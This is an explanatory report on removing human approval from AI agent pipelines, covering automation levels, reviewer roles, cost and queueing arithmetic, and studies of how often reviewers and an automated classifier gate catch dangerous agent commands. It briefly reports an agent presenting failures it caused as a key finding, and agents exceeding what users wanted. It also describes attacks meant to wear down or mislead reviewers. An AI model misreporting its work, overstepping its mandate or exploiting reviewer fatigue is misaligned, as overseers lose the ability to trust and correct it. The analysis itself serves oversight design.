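# Removing human oversight from AI automation pipelines: what is gained and what safeguards are lost

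## What people do in an AI pipeline, and what it means to remove them

Companies increasingly give AI systems office work that takes several steps, such as fixing a program and deploying the fix, or settling a customer's complaint. In many of these systems, a person approves the important steps before they take effect. Removing human oversight means taking that person out, wholly or in part, so that the work continues without waiting for approval. The company saves time and wages. The safeguards it loses depend on what the person was doing, and the usual term, "human in the loop", covers very different jobs.

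A pipeline is a series of steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. Ordinary software can run these steps by fixed rules. In the pipelines this report covers, an agent performs some or all of them. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools to complete a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition, in which the agent is the whole software system around one or more models. A tool is software that lets the model act on something outside itself, and a tool call is a single use of one. The model writes a request in a set format, for example to look up an order number or to send 40 dollars to a card, and a conventional program executes it. Until the program executes the request, the model has only produced text, so the moment before execution is a natural place for a checkpoint,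 a point at which work stops until a person or a program has checked it.

### The refund pipeline

Suppose a retailer runs a pipeline that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides on a refund, pays it and writes to the customer. It handles 1,000 cases a day, and 2% of its decisions are wrong. A wrong payment costs the retailer $80 on average. Having a person review a case takes three minutes and costs $1.50. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

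At those rates the pipeline makes 20 wrong decisions a day. If each one leads to a wrong payment, the retailer loses 1,600 dollars a day without review. This is a simplification, since some errors would deny customers refunds they deserved and lose their goodwill instead. Reviewing every case takes 50 hours of staff time a day and costs 1,500 dollars, so reviewers would have to stop almost all of the 20 errors to cover their cost through prevented losses alone.

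### In the loop, on the loop, and out of it

With a human in the loop, a person must approve before the pipeline continues, so the retailer pays no refund until a clerk has agreed to it. With a human on the loop, the pipeline runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, no person approves or watches the run, and people only set it up beforehand or see the results afterwards. MITRE, an American research organisation, makes much the same distinctions for aircraft, where the crew may have to agree to the system's action, may only be able to veto it, or may have no role.

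Writers do not use these terms uniformly. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow a model from the theory of computation in which a machine can pause to query an outside source. They call this a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results, and they do not count halting as one of those results. A clerk who can only accept or block a proposed refund therefore answers no real query. Chiodo and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring" and place it on the loop, though they grant that the power to block is a crucial safety role. A clerk who chooses the final amount from several options performs an "endpoint action", and one who exchanges questions and answers with the system throughout the case has an "involved interaction". Under the definitions in the previous paragraph, all three clerks are in the loop, because the system cannot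 pay the refund until they act. The distinction still matters in practice, because a clerk who can only accept or block a refund cannot correct a wrong one.

"Full automation" also differs from the "full autonomy" that appears in many rankings of AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, includes a scale whose top level is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, and it notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Full automation requires far less. The refund pipeline is fully automated as soon as the retailer stops assigning anyone to approve or watch, even if the model is ordinary. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task.

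### Degrees of removal

Long before language models, engineers graded systems by how much of the work people did. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Here is the scale in its usual condensed form, applied to the refund decision and payment.

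| Level | Who does what |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The clerk decides and pays without help |
| 2 | The program lists all the possible outcomes; the clerk chooses |
| 3 | The program narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The program suggests one refund |
| 5 | The program suggests one refund and pays it if the clerk approves |
| 6 | The program pays after a set delay unless the clerk vetoes |
| 7 | The program pays, then always informs the clerk |
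| 8 | The program pays and informs the clerk only on request |
| 9 | The program pays and determines whether to inform the clerk |
| 10 | The program decides and pays, and ignores the clerk |

Up to level 5, no money moves without a person's consent. At level 6, the clerk is on the loop. From level 7 up, each payment is fully automated, and the levels differ in how much the clerk is told about it. Even at these levels, the label depends on whether it describes a single payment or the whole pipeline. A clerk who reads the notices as they arrive and can halt the rest of the day's run is still on the loop for the pipeline, though she can't stop the payment she has just read about.

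Recent work on AI agents still builds on the scale. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of graded autonomy to Sheridan and Verplank, then adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs but can influence the run only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

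A single level rarely describes a whole pipeline. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the title of the original 1978 table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction that later users mostly forgot. Each step of the refund pipeline can have its own level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a framework for deciding which of four functions to automate and how far. With their rough equivalents in the refund case, these are acquiring information (reading the complaint and finding the order), analysing it (judging whether the complaint holds up), selecting a decision or action (settling on an amount), and carrying the action out (paying it and writing the letter). The retailer could automate everything except the choice of amount,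 or automate that choice and keep a person on the payment.

Automating one of these functions changes the others, even though they are separable in principle. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. Suppose the agent condenses each complaint into two lines for the clerk, and one summary omits that the customer has already claimed for the same parcel. The company has not changed the approval step, and the clerk keeps her authority, but her approval is a much weaker check than when she read the file herself.

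### Five jobs

Deciding how much human involvement to keep requires some idea of what the human is for. Legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to do. They list nine possible roles and observe that one person often fills several at once. Some of these roles have little to do with running the process well. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job, and a "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks. Five jobs matter most to how a pipeline works, and they overlap only partly with that list.

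One job of a person in an AI pipeline is to catch errors by comparing the output with the facts and correcting it. Crootof and colleagues separate plain mistakes from decisions that follow the general rule but do not fit the particular case, and from systematic bias against a group. Refunding the wrong customer is a plain mistake. Refusing a refund because the complaint came a day after the deadline, when the parcel itself had arrived late, follows the rule but does not fit the case. The catch rate measures how well a checkpoint does this job, as the share of errors reaching it that it stops. Crootof and colleagues give the cautionary example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer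 took part, 44% of the alleged frauds were wrong. That is still a dismal result for a process with a person in it, and the gap between the two figures is not a catch rate because they cover different cases.

**Authorising actions.** Permission is separate from correctness. A 900-dollar refund may be correct and still need a manager's approval. A company can authorise actions case by case or in advance through a rule, such as one that allows refunds under 50 dollars without approval. Advance rules require someone to specify which actions are consequential. How an agent can reliably identify those actions is an open problem, according to Feng and colleagues.

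**Stopping or undoing a run.** A person who does this fills what Crootof and colleagues call a resilience role, like a pilot who takes over when the autopilot fails. The role requires a working control and someone in a position to use it. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the 1978 table included no stop function, even though it described a computer that informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it." A rollback undoes an action by restoring the state that existed before it, which is simple for a database entry but much harder for money a customer has spent.

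Somebody has to give the customer a reason for the outcome, and somebody has to take the blame if the reason is bad. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But organisations can also blame a person who had none of these.

**Learning how the process works.** A clerk who reads complaints all day learns that one courier keeps breaking parcels, or that the refund rules make no sense for gifts. Nobody assigns this job, and it is not among the nine roles. Feng and colleagues make a related argument, that working directly on a task builds skill, so an agent might leave some of the work to its user even when it could do it all.

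Two firms can both say they have taken the human out of the loop and yet have lost different safeguards. If a single clerk approves every refund and nobody else at the retailer has anything to do with the pipeline, removing her removes all five jobs. A larger firm may lose less by removing its clerk, because a manager has written the spending rules and answers for them, and an engineer on call can halt payments at any hour. That firm loses the catching of errors and most of the learning, but people still handle permission, stopping and responsibility. It may also give part of the clerk's checking to an automated gate, a program that allows or blocks an action before it runs.

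### Two hard cases

Whether a clerk who approves all 1,000 refunds without opening them is in the loop depends on the test applied. Feng and colleagues name such rubber-stamping as a danger of designs in which the user only approves, and attention does tend to fade as requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue. Under the test of Chiodo and colleagues, the answer depends on the design. If the clerk could change the amount and the pipeline would pay what she entered, the query is real, even if she always approves. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) also requires that a person have some meaningful influence over particular cases. It cites guidance from European data-protection regulators that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The clerk has the authority but exercises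 no influence over the refunds.

It seems best to say both that the pipeline has a checkpoint and that the checkpoint catches nothing, rather than choose a single label for the clerk. The retailer loses 1,600 dollars a day to errors with or without her. She is still of some use, because she could stop approving if a colleague warned her of a fault, and her name on the approvals gives an angry customer or a court someone to blame. But she also creates a false impression. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process that appears to involve human judgement but does not, and they argue that the confusion deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest decisions. Removing this clerk would at least end the false impression.

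The other hard case is a person who reviews a sample of refunds once a week, after they have gone out. Suppose she reads 100 of the week's 7,000 cases with full attention. That takes five hours and costs 150 dollars, while reviewing them all would cost 10,500 dollars. The pipeline is fully automated by the definitions above, because nothing waits for her and she does not watch it run. Yet she may understand it far better than the clerk who approves everything unread. If she can also rewrite the refund rules, she fits what Chiodo and colleagues call a "human in command", someone who determines how the system works at a high level without handling its cases.

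Her sample will contain, on average, two of that week's roughly 140 wrong decisions. In roughly one week out of eight, it will contain none by chance, even though the pipeline is making errors at its usual rate. When she finds a bad refund, the retailer has already paid it and can only ask for the money back. A fault that begins just after she reads one sample can affect 7,000 cases before she opens the next.

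## What is gained: speed, volume, cost and unattended work

When a person checks each case, the company has to pay the reviewer and customers have to wait. While the clerk in the refund pipeline reads one complaint, that customer and everyone behind them in the queue wait for their money. Removing the clerk removes this wait. The company also hopes to handle more cases, pay less for each, and keep the work going at night. Whether it benefits overall depends on how good the agent's work is without review.

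### Waiting for the reviewer

The clerk takes three minutes over a case, so she can review 20 an hour. If 15 arrive in an hour, she has a quarter of her time to spare. Customers wait all the same, because complaints come in bunches and some take longer to read than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average:

W = 1/(m − a)

Here m is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour, a is the number that arrive per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review. The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in order, arrivals that come at random, and review times that scatter widely around their average (an exponential distribution, in the standard version). With m = 20 it gives these times:

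| Arrivals per hour | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average time per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | 100% | no limit |

When 15 cases arrive each hour, each case spends nine of its 12 minutes waiting and three being read. At 19 an hour, the wait is 57 minutes, although the clerk works at the same speed. From 20 on, she never catches up for good, and the backlog has no limit. At 25, the backlog grows by five cases an hour and reaches 40 after an eight-hour day, which is two hours of work.

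The retailer's 1,000 cases a day, spread over eight hours, come to 125 an hour. Seven clerks with separate piles would each get about 18 an hour, and a case would take 28 minutes on average, including the wait. The clerks would have almost no slack, since a 12% rise in complaints would bring each of them to 20 cases an hour, the most one clerk can read. An eighth clerk would cut the average to 14 minutes at the current volume, but the retailer would then pay for 64 hours of staff time to get 50 hours of reading. At the same wage, the daily cost would rise from 1,500 dollars to 1,920, exceeding the 1,600 dollars a day that the errors cost. A shared pile would shorten the waits somewhat, but it would not let eight people read more cases.

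The formula also shows that a company can get most of the speed without removing the person from every case. If the retailer cuts a clerk's load by about a fifth, from 19 cases an hour to 15, the average time falls by four-fifths, from an hour to 12 minutes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes a prototype along these lines that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A small model looked at each action the agent proposed, approved the routine ones, which were about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. Under such a scheme, the clerk would get about two cases an hour instead of 19, and the average time would drop to a little over three minutes, nearly all of it reading.

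### Nights, parallel runs and volume

A pipeline that needs one person's approval can move past that step only while that person is working, and a 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. If an agent asks for approval at 10 p.m., it waits until morning, however quickly its supervisor reviews requests.

Zhou later replaced his prototype with Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) checks each tool call before it runs. He told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the shared code. The night run therefore removed the human checkpoints during the job and kept one at the end. Nuro also chose work suited to this arrangement. The agents try to improve a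 score that the company's test software calculates, so nobody has to judge whether each change has helped.

According to Vorwerck, across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This figure would be just as high if the agent spent the extra time on a wrong approach.

Running several agents at once multiplies the requests. Zhou keeps three or four sessions open and checks them when he needs to. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October 2026, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). iXBT also reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day.

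Suppose each agent asks for approval six times an hour and a proper answer takes three minutes. Three agents would keep one person busy for 54 minutes of every hour. Four would send 24 requests an hour to somebody who can answer 20, so they would be idle part of the time. With 16, most of the agents would be waiting at any moment. Anyone who runs that many must either approve requests without reading them closely or let most actions through unreviewed.

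In an extreme case, TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that an Anthropic engineer had Claude Fable 5.2 design a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days. If 1,000 agents ran at once and each asked for approval only once an hour, at least 50 people would have to read requests around the clock. Nobody would staff a prototype that way, so without full automation during the run, work on this scale usually wouldn't be done at all.

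### Wages and computing bills

The easiest saving to count is labour. The retailer stops paying 1,500 dollars a day for review, or 1,920 if it wanted the reviews done promptly. Review also makes up a larger share of the cost of each case every year, because the price of AI is falling while clerks' wages are not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If the agent's work on a refund costs 1.50 dollars today, the same as the review, then review is half the cost of a case. A year later, at that rate, the agent's work would cost about 12 cents and review would make up 93% of the total.

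Total spending may not fall, though, because companies use more when prices drop. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used 2,400 dollars' worth of agents a day in October, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was 23,000 dollars. These amounts are based on OpenAI's list prices, not its own computing costs. For an outside customer, 2,400 dollars would pay for 80 hours of the clerk's time. An unattended run that goes wrong at midnight can therefore waste a lot of money by morning, and a company may spend some of what it saves on supervision on computing that a supervisor would have stopped.

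### Consistency, and work too fast for a person

Another argument for removing the reviewer is that people are inconsistent. A clerk may refuse at four in the afternoon what she allowed at nine. Conventional software applies a written rule the same way every time, though this means a wrong rule produces the same wrong result in every case.

Being software does not by itself make agents consistent. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents handled multi-step personal tasks amid emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that scored highest, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.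 A retailer that gave its refund decisions to such an agent could treat two identical complaints differently on the same day.

Consistency is a better reason to automate the checking than to automate the work. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, its classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted, while the testers got worse at blocking them.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review them. When a customer pays by card, the bank has perhaps a second or two to approve the purchase or block it as likely fraud. Shoppers would not wait for a three-minute review, and after the payment a reviewer could only try to recover the money. Full automation of the refund pipeline replaces a slower process that works, but card payments have no workable slower version, so little is lost by removing human review of each purchase. People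 can still set the rules beforehand and later help customers whose cards the program blocked by mistake.

### How users avoid approvals

Many people remove checkpoints that slow them down. Until auto mode became the default, Claude Code by default asked users' permission before running commands that could alter files or reach other systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, so nearly every interruption delayed the work without changing it. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably harmless.

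At some time, 62% of all users had either switched on a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one standing rule that let shell commands through without a question. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run anything in a general programming language such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete a folder as easily as a shell command can.

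The 62% includes both users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command and users who never see a request. The 25% is more worrying, because in those sessions the user had given up approval from the start. Some of those users may have been working on isolated machines where the agent could do little damage, but Anthropic does not report them separately. The company was also making a case for its new default. Still, the figures describe what people did with their own settings, and they make it hard to assume that a company with an approval step on paper has one in practice. It is often more realistic to compare an automated gate with an approval step that staff have already switched off.

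Users still review some actions manually. Zhou does so when Claude Code comments in his name on a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, does so when a session involves the systems that run the live service. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

### More output, and less judgement to go round

Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but it describes no control group. Early adopters may already be more productive or more practised with agents, or they may have more of the routine work that suits the mode. Teams with good automatic tests face less risk from unattended work and would probably ship faster anyway. A manager pressing for output may cause both the switch and the extra pull requests.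 To separate these explanations, somebody would have to assign the mode at random.

Counting pull requests is also a poor measure, because three small ones count for more than one large one and the count doesn't show whether the changes were useful. In most teams a colleague still has to read each one, so 25% more pull requests means 25% more to review, and the team may not get faster even though the author of the code does. If a reviewer can handle 20 an hour and the number arriving rises from 15 an hour to 18.75, the average time from submission to completed review rises from 12 minutes to 48.

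Work can also speed up without removing anybody. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses random assignment to compare two models, not two degrees of oversight. In this pilot, the research organisation gave participants eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Every participant remained involved in the work. If a company upgrades its model and drops its reviewers in the same month, it could easily attribute the new model's speed gain to the removal of reviewers.

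Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that agents at the Japanese online retailer Rakuten close issues roughly ten times faster than before. But the number of tasks keeps rising, and human judgement has become the constraint, which adding more agents does not relieve. The company's shortage has shifted from people who can write code to people who understand the business problem. The account mainly quotes Yusuke Kaji, who runs Rakuten's AI for business. It is a customer story on a vendor's site, intended to sell the product, and it does not explain how Rakuten measured its results.

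Simple arithmetic makes that much plausible. Suppose an issue used to take ten hours of work, plus one hour for a person to decide what was wanted and whether the result was good enough. If agents cut the ten hours to one, the whole issue takes two hours instead of 11. The work is ten times faster, but the issue as a whole is only 5.5 times faster, and the person's hour has grown from 9% of the total to half. If Rakuten then gives its agents ten times as many issues, it needs ten times as many hours of human decision-making.

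Kaji's answer is partly to let the agents check their own work. He says that with earlier models, one wrong assumption at the start could waste a run of five hours or a day unless a person checked on it. He says Fable 5 catches its own mistakes while he sleeps. This would relieve the constraint if it held up in general, but the evidence in the story is his own experience, without error counts.

### Whether the work is good enough

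These gains are worth little if the output is bad. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects span 23 Upwork categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and the finished work that a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

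An agent received the brief and the files and produced its own version. Human graders compared the agent's version with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate, which is the share of projects on which the agent's version was at least as good as the professional's, was 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025.

The rate has risen quickly since. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months, partly because of better software around the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's release announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 reported a rate of 41.3%. That is a large rise for 13 months, but at that rate an agency that sent all of Fable 5.2's work straight to its clients would disappoint more than half of them.

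Mazeika and colleagues' index leaves out projects that require dealing with other people and some that graders could not easily inspect, such as the server side of a website, so it largely omits refunds and software deployment. Its projects are also long and varied, whereas companies tend to automate short, repetitive steps first.

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received roughly the context a new employee would have, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Graders applied the same requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra,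 met 65% of the requirements on average.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six Hong tested met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small research organisation judging its own kind of work, and its standard is probably higher than a typical freelance client's. The two sets of results are compatible because an agent can satisfy many clients and still fall short of what a demanding employer expects.

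Results vary as much between tasks as between models. In OpenAI's internal data, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve its models. Across all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A company deciding whether to remove a reviewer needs the error rate on its own step, because an average across many tasks is of little use for that decision.

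### How rework uses up the time saved

A score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces from an employee, and that somebody has to find and fix each mistake, which can be slow. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the finished write-up would see a result stated with confidence and would have to go back to the runs to discover the error. Somebody would then have to repeat the experiment.

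The trade can be written down. Let T be the time a person needs to do a job alone, c the time to check the agent's version, p the chance that it is acceptable, and r the time to put a bad one right. With the agent, the job takes an average of

c + (1 − p)r

hours of human time. If a bad version is useless and the person has to start again, r equals T, and the agent saves time only when c is less than pT.

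The median job in the Remote Labor Index takes 11.5 hours. At the October 2025 success rate, using an agent for a job of that length saves human time only if checking its work takes less than 17 minutes. At a success rate of 41.3%, the limit is four hours and 45 minutes. If the check takes one hour at that higher rate, the job needs an average of 7.75 hours of human time, about a third less than without the agent. The real saving may be smaller, since agents may succeed mostly on the shorter projects, or larger, because a flawed draft can still be a useful start.

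Dropping the check sets c to zero but doesn't change the rate of bad versions, which the client now finds instead. The change seems to save all 11.5 hours, and the company's own records will show a faster pipeline, but the rework will come later as complaints, refunds and repairs, quite possibly in another department's budget.

When p is high enough, checking is no longer worth the time. Epoch reached that point with one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the researchers removed the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work.

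## How many errors human reviewers catch

Epoch could stop checking its charts because the agent usually got them right. When an agent makes more mistakes, the loss from removing the reviewer depends on the share of mistakes she catches. In the refund pipeline, errors cost 1,600 dollars a day and reading every case costs 1,500, so a reviewer covers her cost only if she catches at least 94% of errors. At 50%, she prevents 800 dollars of losses a day, which leaves the retailer 700 dollars worse off than with no review. If each wrong payment cost 8,000 dollars instead of 80, she would need to catch only about 1% of them.

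In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers planted errors in material for people to review, and in most of these experiments people missed more than half of the errors. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires knowing which items were wrong, which usually means planting the errors. An approval log isn't enough, because a missed error and a correct approval leave the same entry.

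### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. For example, a clerk may approve a refund the agent recommends even though the file in front of her records an earlier claim for the same parcel, or she may never look for an earlier claim because the agent didn't mention one. Automation bias can affect the first request of the day, while approval fatigue builds up over many requests. Much the same conditions encourage both.

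In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by an AI model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident either way.

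At the same rates, the refund clerk would stop about 10 of the day's 20 wrong refunds and object to about 255 of the 980 correct ones, so 96% of her objections would be mistaken. If she keeps hearing that her objections were unfounded, she will probably object less often, which means she will hold up fewer correct refunds but let through more wrong ones.

People also seem to become less careful quickly when an agent succeeds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a hidden mistake and sometimes an obvious one. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when the agent had done one correct piece of work in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

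Repetition has a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users who had to keep clicking "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to people's tendency to make routine decisions quickly and by habit. They add that people don't easily switch to careful reasoning mid-task, which a reviewer has to do when the one dangerous request arrives. An attacker could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

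Reviewers often lack the context to judge a request even when they are paying attention. A command to delete a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on the folder's contents and the reason for deleting it, and the request may show neither. Displaying more information doesn't solve this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its live actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

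Time pressure can also lead reviewers to approve too readily. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide on permissions, admitted that they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Reviewers can also have less reason to object when objecting creates work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error corrected less and accepted more wrong figures than the others. A clerk who must write a paragraph to justify each refused refund has the same reason to approve a doubtful one.

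### One dangerous command

The largest test of approval prompts so far comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

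Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated gate in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and from that the whole comparison follows:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check after the gate would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the gate blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the gate were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so a tired human reviewer is a poor backup for this particular gate.

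Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track anyone over time. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

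With more than a thousand testers, chance explains very little of the gap between 13.6% and 89%. It's less clear how far the result extends to other people and other work. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers were not working on their own code. Testers in a throwaway environment lack the reason a developer has to stop a command that would erase a month of her own work, and they may reasonably assume that a study won't let anything terrible happen.

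The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A gate that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. In an earlier engineering account, Anthropic reported that the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Those cases are subtler than a planted command that is clearly dangerous. Anthropic concludes that for somebody who approves every action carefully, switching to the gate is "arguably a regression".

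The experiment is therefore weak evidence about careful reviewers, but it shows that a stream of prompts gives little protection when people have no particular reason to read them. Anthropic's usage data suggest that many of its customers treat the prompts in much the same way.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something reversible on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live service's database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole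 company, such as leaking all of its source code.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real users and real damage, but the users chose which mode to use. Some, like Kunsman at Gusto, choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. If many users do the same, the manual sessions include more work that could cause severe harm, and they would look worse even if the reviewers were excellent.

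The 2.4% figure could also understate how well the gate works, because auto-mode sessions probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

Both percentages are also shares of the sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged, and those systems may flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. If 24 of 1,000 flagged auto-mode sessions contain serious harm and the system then flags another 1,000 harmless ones, the share falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, even though the number of harmful sessions hasn't changed. A model graded the sessions, so the result also depends on how well its grades match the judgement of people who know what each action did. These figures are evidence against the view that manual approval makes ordinary users much safer, but they are too weak to establish that the gate cuts serious harm by more than half.

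### Reviewers with a stake in the result

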